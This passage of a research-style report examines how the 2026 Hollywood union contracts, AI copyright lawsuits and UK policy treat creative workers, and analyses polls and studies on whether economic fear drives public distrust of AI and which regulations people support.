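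If an actor would have earned $20,000 for a role, the Tilly Tax would require the producer to pay $20,000 into the fund, saving nothing on that actor's wage. Under the 2026 contract, a producer who passes the test may not have to make that payment, while one who breaks the rules may owe more than $20,000 in damages. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so neither side knows how an arbitrator would rule. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty and a bargaining process he expects to take about a month will deter studios. An arbitrator who interpreted the phrase in the studios' favor would weaken that deterrent.

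The 2026 deal also closed the gaps on dubbing and strikes, as the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out.

| Subject | Actors' 2023 contract | Actors' 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent required | Consent required for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Using a replica during a strike | Allowed if the actor had already agreed to the use | Banned where the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work |
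| Pay for a replica that the studio did not make | Open to negotiation | At least the daily minimum rate, plus residuals where an actor would get them |
| Replica made from existing footage, without a scan | Not explicitly covered | Same protections as a scanned replica |
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Also the "significant additional value" test, a strict timetable and possible damages |

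Both unions gained much less on training. A studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must now tell the writers' guild, which can ask to discuss the licence and any pay for writers. The guild's summary mentions no guaranteed payment. The actors' clause is similar and applies when an unaffiliated company pays a studio for performances to train a publicly available system. It apparently would not require a studio to tell the actors' union if the studio trained its own model on its own films.

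TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that members approved both contracts by large majorities, 90% at the WGA (2026) and over 91% at SAG-AFTRA. These votes don't show whether members were content with the AI terms. The writers' deal also brought at least $321 million in extra contributions to a strained health fund, and the guild's president named that money first among the deal's achievements.

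### Consent and payment for training

Copyright gives novelists more leverage over AI training than it gives screenwriters or actors. A novelist usually owns the copyright in a book, while a studio usually owns the scripts and footage it pays for. If courts decide that AI companies need permission to train on copyrighted work, the companies will have to ask the studio for many films.

Williams (2026) noted in November, in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, that American courts have not settled whether AI training counts as fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. The last factor lets them consider some lost income, such as reduced sales of a novel, but it is much harder for them to take into account the novelist's lost copywriting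 jobs.

In June 2025, two federal judges ruled in cases against Anthropic and Meta over training AI on books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both decisions depended on the facts before each judge. The judge in Anthropic's case considered the training separately from the company's storage of pirated books, and found that the training was fair use. According to Silicon Canals, that ruling still stands but does not bind courts in other cases.

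Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. That is about $3,100 for each of the 482,460 books covered. Only claimants share the money, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports claims for 440,490 books, which would raise the figure to about $3,400 per book before legal costs. Publishers receive some of the money.

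Claims in the Anthropic settlement covered 91% of the books, whereas by some estimates fewer than 10% of eligible people usually take part in a class action. The high rate does not necessarily show how strongly authors feel about AI, because the $3,000 payment gave them a reason to claim whatever their views, and publishers could claim too. The settlement resolved claims about how Anthropic obtained the books, so it does not set a price for training on them or give authors the right to be asked first.

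A September 2026 ruling was more favourable to copyright owners. A federal appeals court found that Ross Intelligence had no fair use defence for training a legal research tool on material from Thomson Reuters, which sells a competing service. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, sees the ruling as a warning to generative AI companies facing lawsuits in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* points out that Ross's tool did not generate text. The tool also served the same purpose as the original material, whereas a chatbot trained on a million novels competes less directly with any one of them.

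A group of cases against OpenAI may do more to settle whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. CCIA, the trade association for large technology companies, argues in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that it is, and calls these cases the most important opportunity yet to resolve the issue. In October 2026 the writers', actors', directors' and musicians' unions filed a joint brief supporting The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft.

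In March 2026, the British government announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out system that Collett's novelists disliked, but it has not chosen an alternative. In October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, complained in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) that the government had yet to say what regulation it intended. She also asked when it would begin the consultation on digital replicas that it had planned for the summer.

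Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a law that would make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Authors can hardly demand payment if they can't find out whether a company used their books. The petition says it "isn't about rejecting technology". The government replied in August that it would look at best practice on disclosure, which is less than a legal duty. British courts have so far given copyright owners little help. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, failed in the High Court in 2025 to hold the image-generator company Stability AI liable for infringing its copyright. It took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

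### The case for generative AI in creative work

Some creative workers like what AI tools do for them. A social media manager told Anthropic's interviewer that automation left more time for filming and editing, the best parts of the job, and made the work less stressful. A music producer asked chatbots for unusual pairs of words and often found an idea for a song among them. Neither gave AI the part of the work they cared about. A rule banning AI from all creative work would take these benefits from people it was meant to protect.

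Customers can gain too. A small shop that could never afford a photographer at $2,000 a day can now use AI to make decent pictures of its products, and no photographer has lost a booking. But when a creative director who used to pay that rate uses AI instead, a photographer does lose work. The number of AI-generated pictures therefore overstates how much work photographers have lost, though nobody can tell from the pictures by how much.

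As a warning, the novelist Tracy Chevalier compares machine-written books to machine-made jumpers, which most people buy because hand-knitted ones cost more. A defender of AI could reply that cheap knitwear clothed people who could not afford handmade, and that cheap fiction might likewise reach more readers. This argument is weaker for books, since a secondhand or library copy of a human-written novel already costs little or nothing. It is stronger for works that are expensive to make, such as films, where AI might let people without a studio's budget tell their stories.

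In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) argues that giving AI developers easier access to training data always reduces the direct benefits to its owners, so lawmakers have to choose between the two instead of looking for a perfect balance. He warns that a country that restricts training too much may end up without AI suited to its language and culture. He favours the European Union's opt-out system, with standard machine-readable notices so that developers can tell who has objected. He adds that copyright still applies to a model's output, even where training is free. Meta paid for the research, which is a reason for caution, but the trade-off is still real.

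Checking a model's output would catch a copied chapter, but it would not help authors who object to training itself or whose style the model imitates without copying any passage. If 93% of novelists did opt out, developers who wanted recent fiction would still have to negotiate with most of its authors. The choice between opt-in and opt-out would then matter mainly for people who never heard about the system or found it too much trouble to use.

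Perhaps the most hopeful argument for human artists is that audiences will still want their work. Kevin Duffy, founder of the small publisher Bluemoose Books, plans to put an AI-free stamp on his covers and let the public decide. But some of the people Collett consulted feared that the human-written novel would become a "luxury item" beside free or very cheap machine-written fiction. Neither Collett's survey nor Anthropic's interviews measured what readers will pay for.

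Demand for human-made work probably differs from one kind of work to another. If the voice actor is right about industrial voice acting, companies that need a voice for a training video don't much care whether it belongs to a person. Readers of literary fiction may care a great deal, and Collett's respondents thought writers of romance, thrillers and crime were in the most danger. A shop could test how much readers care by selling similar books with and without an AI-free stamp at different prices. Without honest labels, readers may not know which books were written by people, so sales figures can't measure whether they prefer human authors.

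## How much of the distrust of AI comes from economic fear

Americans choose job loss most often when pollsters give them a long list of possible harms from AI. When people answer in their own words, usually only two or three in ten mention work or the economy. The others mention wrong answers, lost skills, fake videos or the companies that sell AI. Economic fear is therefore among the most common reasons for distrusting AI, but probably not the main reason for most people who distrust it.

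Some economic objections to AI have little to do with losing work. A retired couple may oppose a data centre because it could raise their electricity bill, and a civil servant who feels safe in her job may resent AI for making a few billionaires richer.

### The Public Record poll

Anthropic (2026) paid for the Anthropic Public Record, a poll in which YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (people becoming unable to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. A rogue AI came last at 27%, as The Decoder reported. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, and among both Democrats (67%) and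 Republicans (62%).

Anthropic counted people as worried if they chose any of the top four points on the scale, starting at "somewhat worried". A stricter cut-off could change the order, since a harm that mildly worries many people can outrank one that severely worries a few. Respondents could also mark as many harms as they liked, so job loss was one worry among others for the 64%, and many of them may have had other people's jobs in mind.

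The top concern can change depending on which concerns a survey lists. For *What concerns people about AI*, researchers asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns from 0 to 4. According to a reader's comment on the study, misinformation averaged 3.2, scams 3.11, authoritarian control 3.05 and job losses 2.8. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% job loss. That poll also asked about data centres, which may have made respondents think of electricity.

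In the Public Record, worry about job loss rose with education and was nearly 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those who had not gone beyond high school. Worry was lower among people who used AI at work every day (54%) than among those who never used it (70%). Because the heaviest users were more likely than average to have a college degree, the education gap might be wider among people who use AI equally often.

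Hartley and colleagues found more fear among AI users, but they asked workers about their own jobs, while the Public Record covered job loss from AI in general and included people who don't work.

Anthropic sells AI, and it promotes its own policy proposals at the end of the article about the poll. It has a commercial reason to favor one of its explanations for why fear varies with AI use, that experience with AI makes people less afraid. But it also published a result that reflects badly on its industry, that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, fewer than trusted the federal government (20%) or independent experts (43%).

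Readers can check the dates, quotas, weighting and definition of "worried" used in the poll Anthropic and YouGov ran. The stated margin of error of 0.6 points covers only random sampling error, not any difference in attitudes to technology between people who join online panels and people who don't.

### What Claude users said

The other large study is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the main report on the company's interviews with 80,508 Claude users. A version of Claude interviewed people in 159 countries during one week in December 2025. It asked what they hoped AI would do for them, and then whether AI could develop in ways that went against their hopes or values. Claude sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could count in several.

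| Concern | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Weak laws or oversight | 14.7% |
| Misinformation | 13.6% |
| Surveillance and loss of privacy | 13.1% |
| Malicious use | 13.0% |
| AI that escapes control or threatens extinction | 6.7% |

The jobs category includes inequality and stagnant wages, so fewer than 22.3% were necessarily afraid of losing work.

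Unreliability probably came first because the interviewees used AI and had run into its mistakes. One employee in Brazil had to take photographs to convince a chatbot that it was wrong. In a separate count of everything people said in the interviews, 37% complained that errors made AI a poor guide to decisions, and most of them (29% of all interviewees) had experienced this themselves. Only 18% talked about economic displacement, and 4% had seen it happen.

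The gap between 64% in the poll and 22.3% in the interviews is mostly due to how Anthropic asked. People in the poll marked items on a list, while people in the interviews answered an open question and mentioned only what came to mind. The gap remains when both groups have experience with AI. Among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% marked job loss, while 24.6% of North American Claude users brought up jobs or the economy.

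Other studies with open questions found similar shares.

| Study | Who answered | What they talked about | Share who raised work or the economy | Leading complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, December 2025 | 80,508 Claude users worldwide | How AI could go against their hopes or values | 22.3% | Unreliability |
| Change Research, February 2026 | 1,741 US voters | How AI will change things within five years | About 20% | Job loss and economic harm |
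| YouGov, April 2026 | 1,184 US panel members who chose to take part | What they would tell the leaders of AI companies | 29% | Inaccurate or biased information |

In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, job loss was by far the most common theme, ahead of misinformation and the loss of skills. Since the sample included people who avoid AI, this supports the idea that complaints about unreliability come mainly from people who use it. But the question was about the next five years, which invites predictions about jobs more than complaints about today's errors. When YouGov asked people what they would say to the heads of AI companies, 32% mentioned corporate responsibility and trust, slightly more than mentioned work.

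### How a less common concern can predict attitudes better

Claude also rated each interviewee's overall attitude to AI from 1 to 7. Anthropic reports that concern about jobs and the economy was the "strongest predictor" of this rating, even though more people mentioned unreliability. A less common concern can still predict attitudes better if the people who raise it feel very differently about AI from the people who don't.

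Suppose 330 of 1,000 users have a negative view of AI. These numbers are invented, but the shares who raise each concern are close to the real ones.

| Concern | Negative among people who raise it | Negative among everyone else | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 95 of 270 (35%) | 235 of 730 (32%) | 3 points |
| Jobs and the economy | 110 of 220 (50%) | 220 of 780 (28%) | 22 points |

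In this example, someone who complains about errors is hardly more likely than anyone else to dislike AI. A programmer who finds AI worth the trouble may complain about its wrong answers every day because she uses it every day.

The interviews suggest one reason why worry about jobs might affect attitudes to AI more than other worries do. People who talked about a harm often talked about a matching benefit too. For example, those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. This overlap was weakest for money, where the correlation between hoping for economic gains and fearing displacement was 0.16, compared with an average of 0.25 across the five pairs that Anthropic studied. People worried about displacement may therefore have been less likely to see a benefit that offset their worry.

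Regions where more people raised concerns about jobs or the economy also tended to have more negative views of AI, as Anthropic describes. In North America, 24.6% raised these concerns and 34.5% had a negative view, while in sub-Saharan Africa the figures were 18.2% and 24.2%. Across all 12 regions, the correlation between the two figures is about 0.73. Central Asia is an exception, with the least concern about jobs (15.9%) but a nearly average share of negative views (31.1%). The "negative" group apparently includes people with neutral views, since the average negative share of 33% and the 67% whom Claude rated positive add up to 100%.

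Regional averages can't show that worried individuals are the ones who dislike AI. Richer regions also differ in other ways. Western Europeans, for example, were more worried than average about surveillance.

A more serious problem is that Claude judged people's attitudes from the same interviews in which it counted their concerns. Someone who talks at length about mass unemployment sounds gloomier than someone who complains about a made-up citation, and Claude may have given the first person a low rating even if they like AI. Part of the link could come from this difference in tone. A separate question asking people directly how they feel about AI would have avoided the problem.

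Anthropic does not say in the main article by how much jobs led the other concerns. It describes its categories and publishes many quotations, so readers can judge whether the definitions make sense, but they would need the full transcripts to check whether Claude applied them correctly. Anthropic did release the interviews from its earlier study of 1,250 workers.

Anthropic concludes that jobs are "more salient than any other issue", but interviews with a company's customers can't show what moves people to vote or act.

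YouGov's results give some reason to doubt Anthropic's finding. YouGov scored how positively people talked about each topic, from 0 to 10. Work scored 3.3, and people were more negative about long-term existential risk (2.5), environmental effects (2.9) and misuse (3.1). YouGov's analysts thought many people found jobs worth mentioning but had little more to say about them. But the scores measure how people talked about each topic, not their overall view of AI, so Anthropic's finding could also be right.

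### Skills, truth and control

Fear of losing human abilities is the strongest alternative to job fear as an explanation for distrust of AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults, 57% of whom rated AI's risks to society as high. Pew asked those people for their main reason, and the most common answer, given by 27%, was that AI weakens human skills and relationships. Another 18% mentioned harm to accurate information, 17% the difficulty of controlling AI, and 11% crime and other misuse. Pew's discussion of the answers doesn't mention job loss.

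Pew asked about risks to society a few months before Anthropic's poll, and people thinking about society may not think first of jobs. But the worry about skills also appears in answers to Pew's other questions. Of the adults surveyed, 51% were extremely or very concerned that people would get worse at doing things on their own, and 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected it to make them better.

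Like job fear, worry about depending on AI is mostly about the future. In the Public Record, only about a fifth of those who worried about dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Worry was highest among workers in education and in arts and design (61%) and lowest among construction workers (39%).

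Distrust of AI's answers is also widespread among people who don't use it regularly. In the Quinnipiac poll covered in TechSpot's *Americans using AI more but fear job losses*, 76% said they trusted AI hardly ever or only sometimes. People are also reluctant to let AI make decisions. In the survey covered in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, people were more willing to let AI assist with some important decisions than decide alone, but only 34% would let it assist with hiring without making the final call.

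These worries can be hard to separate from fear for one's livelihood. A junior lawyer who lets AI read every contract may never learn to read them well, and may then be easier to replace. Anthropic also found that 75% of Americans thought AI was at least as good as people at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in research in their own jobs. Many of them must have objected for some reason other than AI's ability. They may want to protect their jobs, or enjoy the work.

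### Krugman's five causes

In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman gives five causes of the hostility to AI. The first is that AI executives have warned of mass job losses, as Dario Amodei did in 2025. Krugman argues that AI companies predicted upheaval to impress investors and scare businesses into buying, and that the public believed them. His other causes are that companies force AI on workers and customers, that data centres are ugly and expensive to live near, that people had already stopped trusting technology companies, and that they associate AI with very rich men who will get richer from it.

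Krugman rejects the idea that people always fear new technology. He cites a 1999 survey in which Americans were very positive about computers and the internet, and a 2015 survey in which 71% said technology companies had a positive effect on the country.

Krugman's explanation of job fear is only partly convincing. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) notes that job loss was already one of the top reasons for concern about AI in 2021, long before Amodei's warning. Such warnings didn't create the fear, though they may have made it more common since then. Krugman also offers no direct evidence about the executives' motives, and some executives may have meant what they said.

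General concern about AI doesn't follow the warnings closely either. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and has barely changed since, even though more people now expect job losses. This is evidence against job fear being the main source of distrust.

The complaint about being forced to use AI has better support. Change Research found people in different age groups and parties who resented AI features they could not turn off, particularly in search engines. The complaint is partly about work, since some employers also require staff to use AI, but a retired person who wants the old search results back has no job to lose.

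Data centres seem to matter a great deal to a smaller group. Krugman cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% of respondents would oppose one in their neighbourhood and 14% would support it. But only 12% of YouGov's interviewees brought up environmental or community effects unprompted. Those who did were very negative about them, which may help explain why local campaigns against data centres attract so much attention.

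The timing supports Krugman's point about trust. The public's goodwill toward technology companies had disappeared by 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, so fear of losing work to chatbots can't have caused that decline. But the distrust varies by company. In February 2026, net favourability among voters (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) was +13 points for Google, a major AI company, but −31 for OpenAI and −11 for its product ChatGPT. Some of the hostility seems aimed at particular companies more than at the technology.

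Krugman says his five explanations for distrust of AI can all be true at once, and he doesn't try to measure how much each contributes. Two of them, jobs and inequality, are economic. The fear that AI will make the rich richer fits the Ipsos survey in which half of American workers and jobseekers expected owners and executives to get most or all of the benefits. People can hold that view without expecting to lose their own jobs.

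### When dislike comes first

People may also dislike AI first and worry about jobs afterwards. A man who finds chatbots creepy, or can't stand Elon Musk, may prefer to tell a pollster that he is worried about workers, because it sounds more respectable. His worry may still be sincere, since people who dislike something may find bad predictions about it easier to believe.

Some evidence fits this explanation. *Factors Shaping Public Perception of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Banerjee, 2026), a paper in a student research journal, analysed the answers of 1,074 adults in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. The paper's *Supplementary Materials* (2026) show that people who viewed technology less favourably were more likely to worry about AI replacing workers.

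| Attitude to technology | Worried about AI replacing workers |
|---|---|
| Strongly agree that technology brings opportunities | 58.6% |
| Agree | 72.9% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 76.0% |
| Disagree | 86.5% (only 35 people) |
| Least comfortable with driverless cars (0–2 out of 10) | 77.4% |
| Most comfortable with driverless cars (6–10 out of 10) | 58.5% |

Either a general suspicion of technology or a fear of losing work could produce this pattern. A person who expects machines to take people's work has good reason to doubt that technology brings opportunities, and a taxi driver has good reason to dislike driverless cars. The survey measured everything at the same time, so it can't show which attitude came first. But people who used the internet more often tended to worry more about jobs, which would be surprising if only people who avoid technology were worried.

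In the Public Record, daily users of AI at work were 16 points less worried about job loss than non-users, and also 16 points less worried about cognitive dependency (46% compared with 62%). The equal gaps suggest that people who like AI use it more and worry less about all its possible harms. If using AI mainly taught people that their jobs were safe, the gap should be larger for job loss than for dependency. People who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried about every harm on the list, which Anthropic says probably reflects the outlook of early adopters.

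Dislike of AI can't explain all fear of job loss, however. Hartley and colleagues, and Anthropic in its economic analysis of the Claude interviews, found that workers feel more threatened when AI can do, or already does, more of the tasks in their occupation. If people who dislike AI cited job loss only because it sounds respectable, the plumbers among them should cite it about as often as the programmers.

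To separate the two directions, researchers could survey the same people every few months and check whether their opinion of AI usually falls before or after their fear for jobs rises. That still wouldn't show how much either attitude affects what people want governments to do. The daily users at work and at home were less afraid of AI, more trusting of AI companies and less inclined to slow development, yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of all respondents.

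## Which policies worried people support

In the Public Record poll, 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but people who gave that answer may want different policies. A truck driver may want a law that keeps a human at the wheel, a laid-off copywriter may want longer unemployment benefits, and a retired engineer may only want companies to test powerful models before releasing them.

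Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, says his main concern about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), he imagines self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. Some policies would do much more than others to help a driver whose employer bought such trucks.

| Kind of policy | Example | What it would do for the driver |
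|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | A tax on firms that replace workers with AI | Might delay the purchase |
| Compensating | Longer unemployment benefits | Would help with his bills after a layoff |
| Adaptive | Free retraining | Might help him find other work |
| Workplace rule | A duty to tell workers when AI monitors them | Would tell him how his employer tracks him, but wouldn't save his job |
| Safety rule | Tests of powerful models before release | Little, unless the tests delayed the software |

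Workplace rules govern how employers use AI on their staff. Safety rules are meant to prevent harm from AI itself, such as a system that people can no longer control.

### The pace of AI and the protection of workers

Theusch was commenting on a poll by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The center interviewed 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. NORC draws its panel at random instead of letting people sign up, so its results are more trustworthy than those of most online polls.

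In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, about a quarter said the pace was right, and 8% said it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on both priorities.

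Republicans were therefore more likely than Democrats to want workers protected but not think AI is moving too fast. Their answers about pace may partly reflect loyalty to President Trump, who has opposed slowing AI down. On AI, 23% of people trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

If 80% of adults want workers protected and 80% want AI kept under human control, at least 60% must want both, since each group leaves out only 20%. This overlap makes it hard to tell from this poll whether people want control because they fear for jobs or because they fear the machines themselves. Theusch mentioned both fears, first talking about driverless trucks and then about the killer robots in the film *Terminator*.

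Respondents rated each priority separately, so they could rate all of them as important. About half also gave a high rating to promoting technological innovation, so at least three in ten rated both innovation and protecting workers highly. "Protecting workers" could mean anything from banning driverless trucks to training people to repair them, and "too fast" also leaves the remedy unclear.

### Complementers and substituters

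Knowing how people think AI will affect the economy helps to identify which remedies they prefer. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians what AI would do to prices, product quality, wages and hiring, and whether it would complement or replace workers' skills. YouGov ran the survey in November 2023 (Magistro 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*).

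The researchers used latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people who tend to give the same combination of answers. Counting each person's pessimistic answers would not distinguish someone who expects layoffs and cheap goods from someone who expects rising prices and no layoffs. Software estimates how large each group is and how likely its members are to give each answer. Researchers usually repeat this with different numbers of groups and keep a version that fits the answers well without being too complicated.

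The result is a set of probabilities, as in this invented example with two groups and two questions.

| | Substituters | Complementers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 40% | 60% |
| Say AI will replace workers | 90% | 20% |
| Say AI will lower wages | 80% | 30% |

Suppose Anna says that AI will both replace workers and lower wages. Substituters who give both answers make up 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288 of the population, and complementers who give both make up 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036. Anna therefore has an 89% chance of being a substituter, which is 0.288 ÷ (0.288 + 0.036). Ben expects AI to replace workers but not to lower wages, and the same calculation gives him a 46% chance. The analysis would narrowly classify him as a complementer, even though he expects workers to lose their jobs.

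In the real survey, Borwein and colleagues settled on four groups:

- Complementers expect AI to make workers more capable, and tend to expect new jobs, higher wages and lower prices.
- Substituters expect AI to replace workers and make economic conditions worse.
- Skeptics doubt that AI will have the effects people promise.
- Uncertains don't know what to expect.

In Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, "substituters", who expected AI to replace workers, were significantly more likely to support automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. "Complementers", who expected little harm, were more likely to favour retraining, education and social insurance. Haslberger and colleagues found views similar to the complementers' in Britain, where people who had just used ChatGPT wanted more help for workers and fewer limits on AI.

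Limits on immigration don't slow AI, but substituters may support them because they want to protect existing jobs from any competition. Magistro also says that substituters tend to be more conservative, and conservatives often favour such limits for other reasons. Political leanings may therefore explain some of the link between people's beliefs about AI and the policies they support.

The groups also shared some policy preferences. Across the whole sample, people in both countries ranked retraining first, regulatory oversight second and a stronger safety net third, whichever party they supported. This agreement is partly due to the vagueness of the word "retraining". Magistro points out that it could mean teaching people to use AI or preparing them for work that AI is less able to do. A complementer might have the first meaning in mind and a substituter the second.

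The politics of the issue may have changed since 2023. Substituters leaned conservative then, but in 2026 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast and to worry about job losses in their own household. Perhaps Democrats grew more hostile to AI as a Republican president embraced it. The surveys also asked different questions, and someone who wants AI to slow down may not want a tax on automation. Magistro calls attitudes to AI "still very malleable", and she and two colleagues have begun a two-year project to track them.

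*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI among Politicians and the Public* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and finds systematic differences in how the two groups think AI will affect firms, consumers and workers. A policy that appeals to worried voters could therefore have few supporters in office.

### Safety or innovation

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average answer was 5.28, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. The United States averaged 5.40.

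Lundgren and Tallberg then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals that differ in several ways at once. A respondent might have seen this pair:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where they apply | National level | International level |

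Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, and a computer set the features of each proposal at random. A single choice can't show whether someone picked Proposal 1 for its safety, its government involvement or its national rules. But over 128,151 pairs, the proposals that promised safety were about as likely as the others to involve government or to apply nationally, so if people chose them more often, safety must have been the reason.

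People chose proposals that promised safety about 56% of the time, compared with 44% for proposals that promised innovation. This 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the preference for government over technology firms, or for international over national rules. People also chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, which suggests that many people's preference for safety was not very strong. The order does not bias the result, because safety proposals came first as often as second.

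Three of the nine pairs were about AI at work, and the others were about policing and war. People preferred safety about equally in all three areas. For AI at work, however, they had no clear preference about whether government or technology firms wrote the rules, perhaps because they see the workplace as a matter for companies.

None of the proposals mentioned jobs. A person who fears a layoff may count it among "AI harms", while another thinks only of accidents or surveillance. Respondents also had no way to choose better unemployment benefits or slower development. Even the innovation proposals were a form of regulation, so people who picked them weren't necessarily against rules. The experiment provides good evidence that people want safety rules, but little evidence about which policies they want for jobs.

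### Who wants regulation most

Lundgren and Tallberg also examined who agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. They had not planned this analysis, and it compares people who already differed, so it is weaker evidence about causes than the experiment. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a risk to society and among those who knew more about it. It also rose with age, education and income. Political ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms were not significantly related to support.

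Occupation made no significant difference either. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people across occupations share concerns about losing jobs. But they sorted respondents into only four categories, one of which combined professionals with managers. That category would include both translators and surgeons, whose jobs AI threatens very differently. The result could also mean that fear of losing a job has little to do with wanting regulation.

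The study's closest measure of job fear is a question about whether AI in the workplace would affect people personally for better or worse. Those who expected it to affect them badly preferred safety over innovation more strongly, as the researchers had predicted. Some may have been thinking of a boss using AI to watch them rather than of being laid off.

People with more education and income supported regulation more. But respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had a weaker preference for safety over innovation, by 8.5 points, than people with none of these. Support for regulation also rose with age in the seven countries, but in the AP-NORC poll Americans under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI's development than those over 60.

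Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, found that support for regulation in Germany varied with voting intention. In their June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people, 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. Support was 94% among people who intended to vote for left-wing parties, 88% among right-wing voters and 84% among everyone else, including non-voters.

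The researchers analysed the survey with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which answers help predict others. They used software to find the arrows that best fitted the data, but ruled out some in advance, such as any from opinions about AI to voting intention. The direction of the arrows is therefore partly an assumption, and the network can't prove that politics causes people to support regulation.

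The best predictor of support for legal requirements was what people thought of the European Union's planned AI law. Of those who considered it not strict enough, 93% wanted legal requirements, compared with 73% of those who found it too strict. This is unsurprising because the two questions are so similar. Cremaschi and colleagues report that opinions of the EU law explained 32.9% of the variance in support, but the figure calculated from their percentages is only about 4.5%. The larger figure is apparently a share of only the variation that the network can explain, which is small because nearly everyone gave the same answer.

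Cremaschi and colleagues separately analyzed people who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, using their own descriptions of the dangers. Whether these people mentioned jobs explained 0.0% of the variance in their support for legal requirements. In the full sample, even seeing AI as a risk made almost no difference to that support, which conflicts with the seven-country study.

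Part of the conflict may come from the answer options. The German respondents could only say yes or no, so someone who mildly favoured legal requirements counted the same as someone who strongly favoured them. On a seven-point scale, the first might choose 5 and the second 7, and how risky each person thinks AI is could explain the difference.

The two studies also measured politics differently. Cremaschi and colleagues used voting intention, while Lundgren and Tallberg combined questions about income equality, public ownership and the role of government. Lundgren and Tallberg also pooled data from seven countries, so any links between ideology and regulation that ran in opposite directions could have cancelled out. In Germany, support was lowest among people outside the usual left and right, a pattern that a left-right scale might miss.

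### Disclosure and human decisions at work

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, published a poll of workers in May 2026. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* reports that the poll covered 1,588 people and that over 90% wanted human oversight of employment decisions. In the AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, 94% said workers should know if their employer uses AI to monitor them. Only 7% of those currently working said their employer had told them how or when it did so, and 70% said it had not.

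These rules would give workers some protection against unfair treatment, but not much against replacement. An employer could disclose its monitoring software, have a manager approve every dismissal and still replace half the staff with AI. Support for disclosure is therefore weak evidence that people fear losing work, since even a nurse who feels sure of her job may object to software that times her breaks.

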